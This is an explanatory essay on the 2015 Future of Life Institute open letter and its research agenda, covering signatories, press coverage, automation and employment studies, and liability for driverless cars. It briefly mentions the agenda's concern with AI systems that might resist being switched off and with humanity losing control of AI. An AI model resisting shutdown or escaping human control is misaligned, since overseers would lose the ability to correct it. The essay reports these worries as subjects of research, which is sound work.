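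The two sides disagreed less about what to do. In *AI Researchers On AI Risk*, the blogger Scott Alexander wrote that sceptics and believers both thought that a couple of bright people should start on the problem and that nobody should panic or try to ban AI research. In his account, the sceptics put more emphasis on avoiding panic and bans, and the believers on starting the work. Krakovna (2015) presented Alexander's conclusions on FLI's site in *What AI Researchers Say About Risks from AI* and concluded that there was less controversy than one might expect.

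This was a fair description of 2015, but Alexander had not taken a random sample. For the "believers" he chose eminent researchers who had made several strong statements about a near-term singularity or extreme risk. The agreement also lasted only while the proposal was small. People who agree on putting "a couple of bright people" on a problem may disagree sharply about whether to spend a billion dollars on it, or whether to stop building the systems. By 2025 some of the believers were calling for a ban.

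### What a signature proves

A signature on the 2015 letter says very little about whether the signatory feared superintelligence, because the drafters had written a text that people could sign either way. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence, makes this precise. If *W* means that a researcher is worried and *S* that the researcher signed, then

P(*W* | *S*) = P(*S* | *W*) × P(*W*) / [P(*S* | *W*) × P(*W*) + P(*S* | not *W*) × P(not *W*)].

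The more comfortable a text is for people who disagree with each other, the less anyone can learn from a signature on it. I made up the following figures to illustrate this, but the pattern does not depend on them. If 30 per cent of AI researchers are worried, and 90 per cent of the worried and 80 per cent of the unworried sign FLI's letter, then about 33 per cent of signatories are worried (0.27 / (0.27 + 0.56)). Knowing that someone signed raises the estimated chance that they are worried by only three points. If 60 per cent of the worried and 5 per cent of the unworried would sign a text about human extinction, about 84 per cent of its signatories would be worried (0.18 / (0.18 + 0.035)).

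The letter was the first call for research on AI's effects that senior AI researchers had signed alongside Yudkowsky and Bostrom in such numbers. A researcher who privately thought safety worth studying could now see from the public list of signatories that the president of AAAI agreed, and could raise the subject with a colleague with less risk of seeming odd.

Signatories agreed that the research was important and timely, and that some of it could start at once. They did not promise to do it, pay for it or delay other work until it was done. They signed as individuals, so Yann LeCun's signature did not bind Facebook, whose AI laboratory he ran.

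### What they signed later

In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, published the *Statement on AI Risk*, a much more demanding text. Its single sentence begins "Mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority" and goes on to compare the risk with pandemics and nuclear war. Going by the names listed, at least 37 of the 112 early signatories of the 2015 letter also signed the statement. The true number may be higher, because the web page shows only part of the list at first. A missing name is also weak evidence of disagreement, since Hawking, for example, had died in 2018.

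The 37 include Horvitz and Selman, who chaired the AAAI panel of 2008–09. That panel suggested reassuring the public about the loss of control, and in 2015 Selman said that he and his colleagues were not very worried about superintelligence. Signing a sentence about extinction was a considerable change for both men. Russell, Norvig, Hinton, Bengio, Yudkowsky, Soares, Christiano and all three founders of DeepMind also signed.

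Many of the 37 had changed jobs, and several had moved into the companies building the most capable systems:

| Signatory | Post in January 2015 | Post in the 2023 list |
|---|---|---|
| Demis Hassabis | Co-founder of DeepMind | Chief executive, Google DeepMind |
| Mustafa Suleyman | Co-founder of DeepMind | Chief executive, Inflection AI |
| Ilya Sutskever | Researcher at Google | Co-founder and chief scientist, OpenAI |
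| James Manyika | McKinsey, a consulting firm | Senior vice-president, Google-Alphabet |
| Viktoriya Krakovna | Doctoral student, Harvard | Research scientist, Google DeepMind |
| Paul Christiano | Graduate student, Berkeley | Director, Alignment Research Center |
| Luke Muehlhauser | Executive director, MIRI | Senior program officer, Open Philanthropy |

Suleyman moved to Microsoft in 2024 to run its consumer AI business, and Sutskever left OpenAI that year to start Safe Superintelligence. Musk founded the AI company xAI in 2023. FLI's page for the 2015 letter also lists Jen-Hsun Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, who is not among the 112 names in *AI Magazine*.

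The careers of Hassabis, Suleyman and Sutskever make their signatures harder to interpret. Someone who signs a warning about extinction while building the technology may believe the warning and think that careful people should build it first. Critics of the 2023 statement suspected that company leaders also gained from it, since it made their products sound powerful and might encourage regulation that suited them. Both explanations can be true of the same person, and we can't tell from a signature alone which applies.

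LeCun is the best-known early signatory on the other side. He has argued in public for years that fears of AI wiping out humanity are overblown, a view consistent with every sentence of the 2015 letter. He shared the 2018 Turing Award with Hinton and Bengio for their work on deep learning. Hinton and Bengio headed the list of signatories to the 2023 statement on extinction risk, but LeCun, then at Meta, did not sign it, according to DW's *Top AI executives warn of 'risk of extinction'*. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* also notes that no leaders from Meta had signed.

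Etzioni, by contrast, said what would change his mind. In 2020 he proposed several signs that human-level AI was getting close, including programs that formulate their own learning problems, fully self-driving cars, AI doctors, and success on limited versions of the Turing test, such as Winograd schemas. These schemas are sentences in which the reader has to work out what a pronoun refers to, such as "it" in "the trophy doesn't fit in the suitcase because it is too big". Language models have since mastered them, so at least one of his signs has appeared.

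Some early signatories have gone well beyond the 2023 statement. In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute (FLI) called for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific consensus that it can be done safely and strong public support. Fortune (2025) reported that Hinton, Bengio and Russell signed, and FLI names Wozniak among the business leaders who did. None of the four was running a company that builds frontier AI systems. Bengio had founded LawZero, a non-profit working on safer AI, which BetaKit's *Canadian AI pioneers Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton join global call* mentions alongside Mila, his Montreal research institute.

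## Why did the press report a warning about killer machines?

FLI released the letter on a Sunday, and the first news stories came out on Monday, 12 January 2015. Some reporters summarised it accurately. Others described it as a warning about rebellious machines or a promise to hold research back, but it contained neither.

### False, slanted and faithful reports

The technology site CNET strayed furthest from the letter's text. *Artificial Intelligence Experts Sign Open Letter to Protect Mankind From Machines* (Statt, 2015) began with a "sociopathic supercomputer that could enslave mankind", which Statt placed decades away. He called the letter a pledge to coordinate progress in AI so that it would not grow beyond humanity's control. The signatories made no pledge and did not mention coordination. The word "control" appears in the letter only once, in "control theory", the branch of engineering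 used to design thermostats and autopilots.

Almost the same sentence appears in TechCentral.ie's *Science and tech giants warn of perils of AI* (2015), a story by Sam Shead of the IDG News Service that ran three days later. Both reporters wrote "safely and carefully coordinate" and ended the sentence with "beyond humanity's control". Neither the letter nor the agenda has a sentence like this, so Shead probably took it from Statt, or both took it from someone else.

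The BBC's headline, *Experts pledge to rein in AI research*, is also false, because the signatories wanted more research. The story itself is mostly fair and covers the hope of ending disease and the threat to jobs. But it has the subheading "Rampant AI" and ends with Hawking's fear that an AI could redesign itself "at an ever increasing rate".

Other editors put alarming headlines on reasonable summaries. Live Science's *Don't Let Artificial Intelligence Take Over, Top Scientists Warn* covers the agenda's questions about employment and ethics, though it also links to "5 Reasons to Fear Robots". Gizmodo's *Prominent Scientists Sign Letter of Warning About AI Risks* says the signatories were not calling for a ban on AI research.

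ITPro's *Stephen Hawking signs open letter against AI "pitfalls"* makes a subtler mistake. It says the signatories wanted robots to do "just what we tell them to", but they had asked for systems that do what we *want*. The agenda's robot vacuum cleaner does just what its designers told it to do, but not what they wanted.

Pictures and captions added to the alarm. The Guardian ran a photograph of the Terminator with its story. CNET showed an ape-like robot called Charlie. According to a blogger's copy of the story, *And just how do you stop every government or scientist from doing* (2015), the caption suggested that Charlie might one day work on the moon or be "a stepping stone toward humanity's destruction". The news agency AFP sent out a calm report, *Scientists urge artificial intelligence safety focus* (2015), but the Malaysian newspaper The Star printed it under the same title with a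 caption that begins "PREVENTING A DYSTOPIAN FUTURE".

AFP's own text mistakenly attributes concerns about weapons, driverless cars and the loss of control to the letter, when they are in the agenda. The Verge made a similar mistake in *Elon Musk and scientists agree* by quoting "meaningful control" as if it came from the letter. Both stories are otherwise faithful, and so is CIO's, whose reporter, Rebecca Merrett, had read the agenda closely. The Register's *Hawking and friends* (2015) has a joke for a subheading ("\*Cough\* Don't enslave us \*cough\*"), but its writer noticed that the letter was much more upbeat than Hawking and Musk usually were.

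### Where the alarm came from

The signatories had given reporters little to quote. Nearly every story quoted the phrase "potential pitfalls", the sentence that AI systems "must do what we want them to do", or both. Neither made a strong headline, so reporters turned to earlier statements by two of the signatories.

Hawking had told the BBC in December 2014 that "the development of full artificial intelligence could spell the end of the human race". By "full" he meant something far beyond the programs of the day, which he called very useful in the same interview. Live Science and the BBC both left out "full", so their reports said that AI in general might end the human race. Most of the stories also repeated Musk's remark about the "biggest existential threat". AFP used no earlier quotations from either man, and its report was one of the calmest.

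Musk encouraged this kind of coverage. According to The Verge, he tweeted a link to the letter and then retweeted a joke in which the first question people ask an AI is whether there is a god, and it replies, "There is now."

Some signatories made the same connection. Toby Walsh, an AI professor in Australia, quoted Hawking and Musk in The Conversation, then wrote that researchers had signed the letter "in response to such concerns". Walsh thought threatening AI was still some way off. He said that AI researchers had spent the last 30 or 40 years predicting it was 30 or 40 years away, and that most of them would still predict the same.

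*Exploring expanding expertise* (Galanos, 2019) studies how warnings from prestigious people shaped the idea of AI as an existential threat between 2014 and 2018. Galanos considers these people undeniably expert in their own fields but questions their knowledge of AI. The open letter could have been an exception, since its signers included the president of AAAI as well as Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig, who wrote the standard AI textbook. But Hawking and Musk were far more famous, and reporters put them in the headlines.

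Reporters also had no one at hand to correct them. FLI had planned the San Juan conference for at least six months without telling the press, and the first stories contained no interviews about the letter. The lack of interviews was partly the reporters' choice, because the letter listed Tegmark as the contact, and Emily Chung of CBC did reach him.

Wired's reporter interviewed three signatories for *Artificial Intelligence Has Arrived, and That Really Worries the World's Brightest Minds* (2015), published on 16 January. Itamar Arel, who founded a company that uses deep learning to trade shares, said that smart machines would certainly take over more blue-collar jobs, perhaps faster than society could adjust. Murray Shanahan of Imperial College London said that more prosaic worries like this needed attention within a few years. Selman again pointed to progress in machine perception as a reason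 for urgency. The interviews improved the story, but it still opened with Musk on stage discussing an intelligence explosion.

### Sofge's rebuttal

In Popular Science on 15 January, Erik Sofge accused CNET and the BBC of reading the letter online, interviewing nobody who had worked on it, and using old quotations from two men who were not AI researchers instead. He called the letter "a pretty bloodless affair". Viktoriya Krakovna told him she was alarmed that the press had written almost exclusively about superintelligence. In Sofge's view, reporters were punishing FLI for being open-minded enough to include the question.

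Sofge was right about how the worst stories came about, but he also accused journalists of lying. Posting his article to the technology forum Slashdot as malachiorion (2015), he wrote in *An Open Letter To Everyone Tricked Into Fearing AI* that tech reporters were getting the story "wrong on purpose". He offered no evidence of intent, and haste is enough to explain why two reporters used the same sentence. The reporters at The Verge and The Register worked just as fast and still noticed how mild the letter was, so the mistakes were avoidable.

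Sofge's article had a slant too. He described the researchers extremely concerned about superintelligence as an "extreme minority" and wrote that FLI wanted the question explored without any particular urgency. Then Musk announced his $10 million gift. In a video, he said, "You can construct scenarios where recovery of human civilization does not occur." Sofge admitted the same day that he had underplayed FLI's interest in superintelligence, or else had underestimated "just how panicked Elon Musk is".

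### How wrong was the coverage?

FLI's founders never hid that it existed to reduce existential risks. When the University of Washington announced that two of its professors had signed, it described FLI as "currently focusing on potential risks from the development of human-level artificial intelligence". The agenda also includes questions about autonomous weapons, a discussion of systems that might resist being switched off, and Horvitz's sentence about superintelligences that "would threaten humanity". A reporter would have been correct to write that the letter's organisers feared losing control of AI.

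The press wrongly reported that thousands of signatories had declared the same fear. Selman, Etzioni and Walsh had signed a request for research, though all three thought the danger distant or exaggerated. The drafters' careful wording added to the confusion, because Bostrom and Etzioni could both sign the letter, and a hurried reporter could not tell from the text whose view it reflected.

Much of the coverage was wrong even about how Bostrom or Hawking thought AI might be dangerous. The supercomputer in CNET's article is a villain that wants slaves. In a Reddit question-and-answer session, a teacher told Hawking that students kept raising the Terminator in class and that the press presented him as believing in "evil AI", though the letter did not say so. Hawking agreed that the media often misrepresented people and said that the real risk was "competence", not malice. He said that people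 who build a hydroelectric dam do not hate ants but will flood an anthill in the valley, and that an AI with goals that differ from ours could do the same to us. Tegmark (2015) reposted this reply in *Hawking Reddit AMA on AI* when Hawking's answers came out in October.

Some journalists also made researchers sound more divided than they were, for example by contrasting Horvitz with Bill Gates, the Microsoft co-founder, who had said that superintelligence worried him. Horvitz appeared on the radio programme Science Friday with Russell and Tegmark in April 2015, and Galef (2015) reports in *Russell, Horvitz, and Tegmark on Science Friday* that all three stressed how much they agreed. Horvitz said that he and Gates were close and had discussed the subject at length. FLI had an interest in emphasising agreement, and Etzioni's later quarrel with Russell showed that researchers did disagree. But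 they disagreed mostly about how urgent the problem was, and hardly anyone argued that AI safety did not deserve study.

FLI did not disown the bad stories. In the *January 2015 Newsletter*, Galef (2015) told subscribers that media outlets around the world had featured the letter, and listed CNET and BBC stories as sample coverage alongside Sofge's attack on them. The publicity probably brought in many of the 4,000 people who signed in the first week.

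### The two letters of 2015

The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, which wanted a ban on autonomous weapons, welcomed the letter and was pleased that the research priorities included weapons. Heather Roff, who had spoken about autonomous weapons in San Juan, belonged to a committee of experts on robot arms control that had co-founded the Campaign. The Campaign quoted the agenda's passages on "meaningful human control" and complained that Merrett's article was one of "unfortunately few serious reviews" in the media. It did not quote the drafters' question about whether anyone could enforce such a ban.

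Six months later, FLI published a second open letter, which called for a ban on killer robots. Hawking, Musk and Wozniak signed again, and the coverage again began with the famous names, as in *Musk, Hawking Warn of 'Inevitable' Killer Robot Arms Race* (Rundle, 2015). This time the headline was fair, because the signatories had warned of such an arms race.

| | January 2015 | July 2015 |
|---|---|---|
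| Request | More research on making AI robust and beneficial | A ban on offensive autonomous weapons |
| Release | Online, after the San Juan conference | At an AI conference in Buenos Aires |
| Signatures | 11,251 by 2026 | 20,171 in a later count, including 2,981 AI and robotics researchers |

The July count comes from the Future of Life Institute. By the end of the year, journalists were treating the two letters as one. Autoblog's *For some reason Elon Musk was named a Luddite this year* (2015) describes a single letter "warning of the dangers of artificial intelligence", signed by Musk, Hawking, Wozniak and a thousand others. The phrase "potential pitfalls" in Autoblog's account comes from the January letter, while the three names and the figure of a thousand match the July reports. The January letter had also passed a thousand signatures within days, so it is unclear which letter the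 writer had in mind, and the writer may not have been sure.

### "Luddites" and "anti-AI"

Autoblog was reporting on an annual award that the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a Washington think tank that promotes new technology, gives for the worst attempt to hold technology back. The award is named after Ned Ludd, the legendary leader of the English workers who smashed mechanised looms in the early 19th century. The list of ten nominees for 2015, published on 21 December, had separate entries for "alarmists" who "tout an artificial intelligence apocalypse" and for advocates of a ban on killer robots (ITIF, 2015).

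Reporters also merged the two entries. The Independent's *'Artificial intelligence alarmists' like Elon Musk and Stephen Hawking* treats both as a veiled reference to the signatories of one letter. The rest of the headline of Raw Story's *Tech think-tank calls Tesla's Elon Musk a 'luddite'* (2015) gives Musk's offence as "comparing artificial intelligence to killer robots", but ITIF had not accused anyone of that.

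ITIF's president, Robert Atkinson, argued that frightening talk about AI would lead politicians and the public to support less research. Russell and Tegmark (2015) replied on 24 December in *Think-tank dismisses leading AI researchers as luddites*. They pointed out that Alan Turing and Norbert Wiener, two founders of the field's theory, had also thought that superhuman machines could cause trouble, and that "luddite" had lost its meaning if it covered Turing, Wiener, Gates and Musk. They wrote that they aimed to keep AI research going by keeping it beneficial, since accidents such as the "Flash Crash", a sudden fall in the stock market, could reduce public confidence in it. They also said that the hardest questions might take decades to answer, so researchers should start long before they needed the answers.

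Their best argument was that AI investment had reached a record while the debate was at its loudest, although Atkinson had predicted that the debate would cost AI its funding. OpenAI had just launched with a billion dollars in promised funding, much of it from Musk, one of the supposed Luddites. Investment might have grown even faster without the warnings, but the record made Atkinson's fear look unfounded.

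Russell and Tegmark were less convincing where they defended both letters at once. The charge of Luddism did not apply to the January signatories, who had not asked anyone to stop building anything, but the July signatories did want to stop one use of AI. Russell and Tegmark answered that bans on biological and chemical weapons had not harmed biology or chemistry. This is a good defence of a ban, but in making it they conceded that the July letter asked for one. Atkinson's suspicion that worry would lead to calls for restraint also looks more justified now, because in 2025 Russell signed FLI's call to prohibit superintelligence.

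The "alarmists" won the public vote with 27 per cent in a field of ten nominees. ITIF (2016) announced the result and quoted Atkinson as saying that Musk and Hawking were not personally Luddites and that hardly anyone invested as much as Musk in AI research, including safety research. His remaining complaint was about language such as "summoning the demon", a phrase Musk used in 2014 that does not appear in the letter.

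The drafters had already faced a similar accusation. In the version of the agenda for *AI Magazine*, Russell and colleagues write that people had called it "anti-AI" and that they "vigorously contest this characterization". They do not name the accusers, but ITIF published its list only on 21 December, when the winter issue was probably finished, so the label most likely came from someone else. In reply, they briefly appeal to researchers' duty to make AI's effect on society a good one. AAAI's decision to print the article was perhaps a stronger answer, since few organisations had more to lose from a campaign against AI.

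## What did the agenda ask about jobs and the economy?

Under the agenda's first heading, "Optimizing AI's Economic Impact", Russell and colleagues ask how society can get the most from AI while limiting unemployment and inequality. They group their questions under jobs, markets, policy and economic measures. FLI's longer list for grant applicants, *A survey of research questions for robust and beneficial AI*, has 16 numbered questions on the same topics.

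### Which jobs, and when?

The drafters cite a single study on the order in which jobs will be automated, *The Future of Employment*, by Osborne and his Oxford colleague Carl Frey. Frey and Osborne (2013) based their estimate on what machines still did badly: handling objects in cluttered surroundings, thinking creatively, and dealing with people. They took 702 occupations from O\*NET, a US database of the skills that jobs require.

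Frey and Osborne first read the descriptions of 70 of the 702 occupations with a group of machine-learning researchers. They labelled only the occupations they felt sure about, giving each a 1 if computers could do all of its tasks, given enough data, and a 0 if not. They then picked nine of O\*NET's ratings, such as finger dexterity, originality and negotiation, to represent the things machines did badly. A statistical model learned how these ratings related to the labels and gave each of the 702 occupations a probability of being automatable. Frey and Osborne counted occupations above 0.7 as high-risk, and these employed 47 per cent of US workers.

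They checked the model 100 times, each time training it on half the labels and testing it on the other half. It ranked a job labelled automatable above one labelled non-automatable about 89 per cent of the time. This shows that the labels were consistent with the ratings, but not that they were correct. The American Action Forum's *Understanding Job Loss Predictions From Artificial Intelligence* points out that choosing jobs on which experts agree does not remove an error the experts share. The model's results also disagreed with some labels. In slides on FLI's website, Osborne and Frey show that waiters were labelled 0, meaning not automatable, but received a probability of 0.94.

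Frey and Osborne wrote that the 47 per cent of jobs they identified were potentially automatable over "some unspecified number of years, perhaps a decade or two". They did not forecast unemployment, and their estimate left out wages, regulation and public resistance. It also ignored the possibility of a machine taking over part of a job and leaving the worker to do the rest.

### From 47 per cent to 9

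Arntz, Gregory and Zierahn (2016), in *The Risk of Automation for Jobs in OECD Countries*, scored individual workers instead of occupations because two people with the same job title often do different work. They matched Frey and Osborne's automation probabilities to Americans in an international survey of adult skills, estimated how the probabilities varied with what people said they did at work, then predicted a new probability for each person. Only 9 per cent of American workers came out above 0.7. The average for 21 countries was also 9 per cent, with Korea lowest at 6 per cent and Austria highest at 12 per cent.

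Bookkeeping clerks show how the two methods differ. Frey and Osborne gave the occupation a probability of 0.98, but Arntz and colleagues report that only 24 per cent of these clerks work without either group work or face-to-face contact. Suppose, to use invented scores, that the task method gives 0.9 to clerks who work alone and 0.6 to the others:

| 100 bookkeeping clerks | Scored by occupation | Scored by task |
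|---|---|---|
| 24 who work alone | 0.98 | 0.90 |
| 76 who deal with people | 0.98 | 0.60 |
| Average score | 0.98 | 0.67 |
| Number above 0.7 | 100 | 24 |

The average falls by less than a third, but the number at high risk falls by three-quarters, because most clerks end up just below the cut-off. This effect probably explains some of the drop from 47 to 9 per cent, since such predictions tend to bunch towards the middle. The 9 per cent figure also relies on the same 70 labels, so it isn't independent evidence. I trust the criticism of the 47 per cent figure more than the figure that replaced it.

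Neither number comes with a date, so nobody can check whether it was right. The predicted order is easier to check. Frey and Osborne expected computers to replace mainly low-skill, low-wage workers, and thought that work requiring creative and social intelligence would be automated last. They expected creativity to protect mathematicians, among others. AI has since proved famous conjectures, while robots that can tidy an ordinary house remain rare. But they were right to put office and administrative support in the first wave.

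### What has happened to jobs

The most detailed evidence comes from ADP, which runs payrolls for US employers. *Canaries in the Coal Mine* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) followed 3.5 to 5 million employees a month at a fixed set of firms from January 2021 to June 2026. Erik Brynjolfsson had signed FLI's letter. The study sorted occupations into five groups by how much of the work a language model could help with, then compared employment with its level in November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT.

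The study found no economy-wide loss of jobs. Employment at the firms studied rose by about 6 per cent, and by about 4 per cent even in the most exposed group. But for workers aged 22 to 25, it fell by 11 per cent in the two most exposed groups and rose by 10 per cent in the other three. Employment of young workers in the exposed groups was therefore 19 per cent lower than if it had kept pace with the others (89/110 ≈ 0.81), up from a 15 per cent shortfall in July 2025. Experienced workers show no comparable gap. Employers mostly hired fewer young people rather than dismissing more of them, and the losses were concentrated in occupations where people use AI to do a task for them rather than to help them do it.

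Brynjolfsson and colleagues call these results descriptive and do not claim that AI caused them. The most serious difficulty is that the gap between the most and least exposed groups shrinks from 18 percentage points to 9 once they account for the share of graduates in each occupation. Something other than AI may have hurt graduate jobs, or AI may hurt young graduates because it can do what they learned at university. The divergence is also weaker in national surveys, and some of it began before ChatGPT. But it has kept widening long after interest rates peaked, which would be unexpected if expensive borrowing were the only cause.

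Two other sources report similar findings. *Graduating into Disruption* (2026), a US Census Bureau working paper, finds that for new graduates in the subjects most exposed to AI, employment is 5 percentage points lower at first and earnings are 13 per cent lower. The Burning Glass Institute, which studies the labour market, and the group RAISE US estimated in November 2026 that the United States has 31.9 million white-collar jobs, 1.5 million fewer than the 2005–19 trend would predict (reported by Irwin and Brown in *1m+ missing jobs*, 2026). The researchers acknowledge that their method can't separate the effect of AI from that of high interest rates or the end of the pandemic hiring boom. It also assumes that the old trend would have continued.

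Other economists have found very little effect. In Denmark, Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard (2025) linked surveys of 25,000 workers in 11 exposed occupations to official records, and ruled out average effects of more than 1 per cent on earnings or hours. This is probably the strongest null result, because they knew which workers used chatbots. However, their data stop in 2024, before AI agents could do long tasks alone. In *The Impact of AI on the U.S. Labor Market*, a study for the investment firm Apollo, Edlich and Slok (2026) compared 321 occupations from 2015 to 2025 and detected no effect on employment. American finance chiefs expected AI to cut about 0.4 per cent of jobs, according to Black Enterprise (2026).

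These findings conflict less than they seem to. Workers aged 22 to 25 make up under a tenth of the ADP sample, so a large fall among them barely changes the average for all ages, and a finance chief who reports planned cuts may not count people the firm never hired. I think AI has probably reduced hiring of young people in exposed office jobs, but nobody has yet established by how much. Forecasts still vary as widely as they did in 2013. Anthropic published three scenarios for American jobs in September 2026, and the headline of Jassem (2026), *How AI could wipe out one in five white-collar jobs*, gives an idea of the high end.

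### Did the less skilled lose most?

"Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence" asked how automation would affect the wages of "less skilled workers", then of creative and information workers, and warned that the losses might follow lines of race, class and gender. So far, AI has most clearly hurt the job prospects of young people trying to start office careers, many of them graduates. The paper was right to include information workers, but Frey and Osborne's model would have led readers to worry about the wrong people.

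The effect on pay may be different. Edlich and Slok found that after 2023 real wage growth in heavily exposed occupations fell by 6.7 per cent overall and 24.3 per cent for service workers, with no significant effect for top earners. That would fit the drafters' worry. But Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that employers had adjusted the number of workers rather than their base pay, so the wage result needs confirming.

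Forecasts also support the worries about class and race, though they are weaker evidence than payroll data. McKinsey expects more than 70 per cent of declining employment to be in the lower-paid two-fifths of jobs (Ramírez, Ellingrud and colleagues, 2026, *Workforce in motion*). It also expects Black and Latino workers to be about 20 per cent more likely than White workers to need a new career by 2035 (Gioino, 2026, *Black and Latino workers are about 20% likelier than White workers*).

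### Which markets?

The drafters expected AI to disrupt finance, insurance and many consumer markets by learning to predict how people and markets behave. Citing a 2013 McKinsey report, they suggested identifying vulnerable markets by their high complexity and the high rewards for navigating it.

This test is too loose to be very useful, because law, medicine and software pass it as easily as share trading does. Employment in finance, information and business services together has fallen by 2 per cent since April 2023, while it has risen by 3.7 per cent everywhere else, according to Axios' *White-collar jobs are under pressure, but the labor market is fine* (2026). So finance belongs on the list, but it isn't special. Large rewards also don't guarantee success. The property website Zillow used algorithms to price and buy houses, but stopped in 2021 after paying too much for many of them.

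Contributors to the longer survey asked which factors make software markets "winner-take-all", such as the near-zero cost of copying a program, and which push the other way, such as the low cost of starting a software company. They also asked whether existing competition law could handle these markets.

### Softening the harm

Most of the policies the drafters list were already familiar: better schooling, apprenticeships, public works, and changes to taxes, the minimum wage and the safety net. They took two ideas from Brynjolfsson and Andrew McAfee's book *The Second Machine Age* (2014). Governments could encourage industries that need many workers, or use the wealth from AI to support people without enough work.

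Economists still disagree about which of these should come first. Irwin and Brown report that Gene Sperling, who advised three US presidents, argued in 2026 for full employment over cash payments. Sperling would spend revenue from AI on jobs in care, teaching and public services, partly because workers with several offers can demand better pay. The drafters gave another reason to care about work itself, writing that "unemployment is not the same as leisure." They cited research linking unemployment to unhappiness and isolation, and asked why some groups who did not need to work, from ancient aristocrats to many citizens of Qatar, had flourished.

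"Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence" suggested that research on a basic income, a regular payment to everyone with no conditions, could help. Two large trials have since tested something close to it. Finland paid 2,000 unemployed people €560 a month in 2017 and 2018. The recipients reported greater well-being than a control group and worked about six days more in the second year. In the United States, Eva Vivalt and colleagues (2024) studied 1,000 people on low incomes who received $1,000 a month for three years, and 2,000 who received $50 a month. The group receiving $1,000 worked about 1.3 hours a week less than the other group, and their income apart from the payments was about $1,500 a year lower.

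Most recipients in these trials did not stop working, which counters the old objection that people given free money would. But the trials are weak evidence about a world with too few jobs, because recipients knew the payments would end, lived among people who worked, and could look for a job in an ordinary labour market. Nobody has tested the situation described in the agenda, and a trial of a few thousand people probably couldn't.

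Retraining has limits. Ramírez and colleagues estimate that about 11 million Americans (range 6 to 16 million) may have to leave declining occupations over the next decade. Only about one in seven of them could move into a growing job with little or no retraining, and roughly 85 per cent of growing jobs require a certificate or other credential. If that is right, licensing rules may matter as much as schools, but the agenda does not mention those rules.

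### Is GDP per head still a good measure?

*Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* suggests that real GDP per head might miss both the benefits and the harms of an automated economy. GDP per head is an average, so it can rise while most people become poorer. Suppose ten people each earn $50,000, and AI then raises their total income from $500,000 to $600,000. If one of them gets $195,000 and the other nine get $45,000 each, GDP per head has risen by 20 per cent, but nine of the ten people are 10 per cent poorer. GDP can also miss benefits that are free to users, such as advice from a free chatbot, because it counts what people pay.

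US productivity growth slowed after 2004. Without the slowdown, GDP in 2019 would have been about $4.2 trillion higher, according to *Policy Strategies for Harnessing AI Productivity Potential* (2021), which attributes some of the slowdown, but not most of it, to unmeasured digital output. Brynjolfsson, Benzell and Rock (2020) describe a "productivity J-curve" in which productivity dips while firms spend heavily on reorganising and training, then recovers when those investments raise output.

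The worry about hidden losses looks better founded in 2026. The core white-collar sectors produce over 40 per cent of American GDP with 20 per cent of the country's workers, and their output kept growing for three years while their employment shrank, according to Axios' *The office job decline may solve a mystery of the 2020s economy* (2026). GDP alone would not have shown that fall in employment. Brynjolfsson and colleagues now publish regular indicators of employment by age and exposure to AI, which is close to the "improved metrics" the drafters wanted.

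### The economists' letter

On 4 June 2015, another group published a letter on these questions alone, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Economy Open Letter* (2016). FLI says the San Juan conference and its own letter inspired the new one. MIT Technology Review's *Open Letter on the Digital Economy* gives the text and the 16 signatories. Brynjolfsson and McAfee head the list, which also includes Mustafa Suleyman and James Manyika, who had both signed FLI's letter. Fewer than half of the signatories were academic economists, and most of the rest were investors and technology executives.

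The Open Letter on the Digital Economy called the digital revolution "the best economic news on the planet", but said that most American households had seen little income growth for 20 years. Its signatories rejected the question of whether robots would "eat our jobs", because it assumes that people can do nothing about it. FLI's signatories had recommended only research, but these signatories also wanted changes in education, infrastructure, immigration and other policies, and asked companies to find ways of sharing prosperity more widely. Wladawsky-Berger (2015) notes that a research agenda accompanied the letter, as one had accompanied FLI's letter in January.

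FLI probably inspired the letter's form more than its content. One of the group wrote of having argued for these policies before, in *Technology is Good Economic News, Not an Enemy* (MIT Initiative on the Digital Economy, July 2015). At least the policy half of the letter would have had much the same content without the San Juan conference.

Brynjolfsson helped organise a more urgent statement eleven years later. More than 200 economists and AI researchers, including 16 Nobel laureates, have signed it, according to the Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *We Must Act Now* (2026). They warn that AI could transform the economy more than the Industrial Revolution did, and much faster. Like the 2015 agenda, they call for more research on the economic effects, but they also want governments to start building policies and institutions while that research is under way.

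## What did it ask about law, weapons, privacy and ethics?

After the economy, "Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence" asks about liability, machine ethics, autonomous weapons, privacy, the duties of computer scientists, and how to judge AI policies. Several countries have since passed laws that answer some of the questions about self-driving cars and privacy. The questions about weapons are the longest set, and governments have made the least progress on them.

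### Who pays when a driverless car kills someone?

"Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence" says that if self-driving cars halved the roughly 40,000 annual deaths on American roads, carmakers might get 20,000 lawsuits and no thank-you notes. (The toll in 2014 was nearer 33,000.) The 20,000 people saved would never learn that they would have died, while the families of the 20,000 who still died could sue a rich company instead of a careless driver.

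Suppose, using invented figures, that each death costs whoever is liable $1 million. If human drivers cause 40,000 deaths a year, motorists pay $40 billion through their insurance. If self-driving cars halve the deaths, their makers pay $20 billion. The makers can add this to the price of the car, and buyers still pay less overall because they no longer pay for the old insurance. But if courts award $3 million per death against a company, the makers owe $60 billion, and the safer cars cost more to insure than the ones they replace. Because self-driving cars halve the deaths, the two kinds of car cost the same to insure when awards against companies are twice those against drivers.

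Awards against companies can be far larger than that. In August 2025 a federal jury in Miami found Tesla one-third responsible for a 2019 crash in Florida that killed Naibel Benavides Leon and badly injured Dillon Angulo. The driver had Tesla's Autopilot on and was reaching for a phone he had dropped. The jury ordered Tesla to pay about $243 million, including $200 million in punitive damages. Autopilot only assists a driver, and this driver was pressing the accelerator, so this was not the fully driverless crash that the drafters had in mind. Still, many American states require drivers to carry only about $25,000 of cover for each person they injure, so a carmaker would have good reason to fear being sued in the driver's place.

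"Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence" cites two law professors on what to do. In 2014, David Vladeck of Georgetown University proposed that makers of self-driving cars should pay for crashes nobody can explain, even if no one proves a fault. Victims would not have to reconstruct the software's decision, and the maker could spread the cost over all its customers. The rule would cut the cost of arguing over claims but not their number. It would probably also make punitive damages rarer, since those depend on misconduct.
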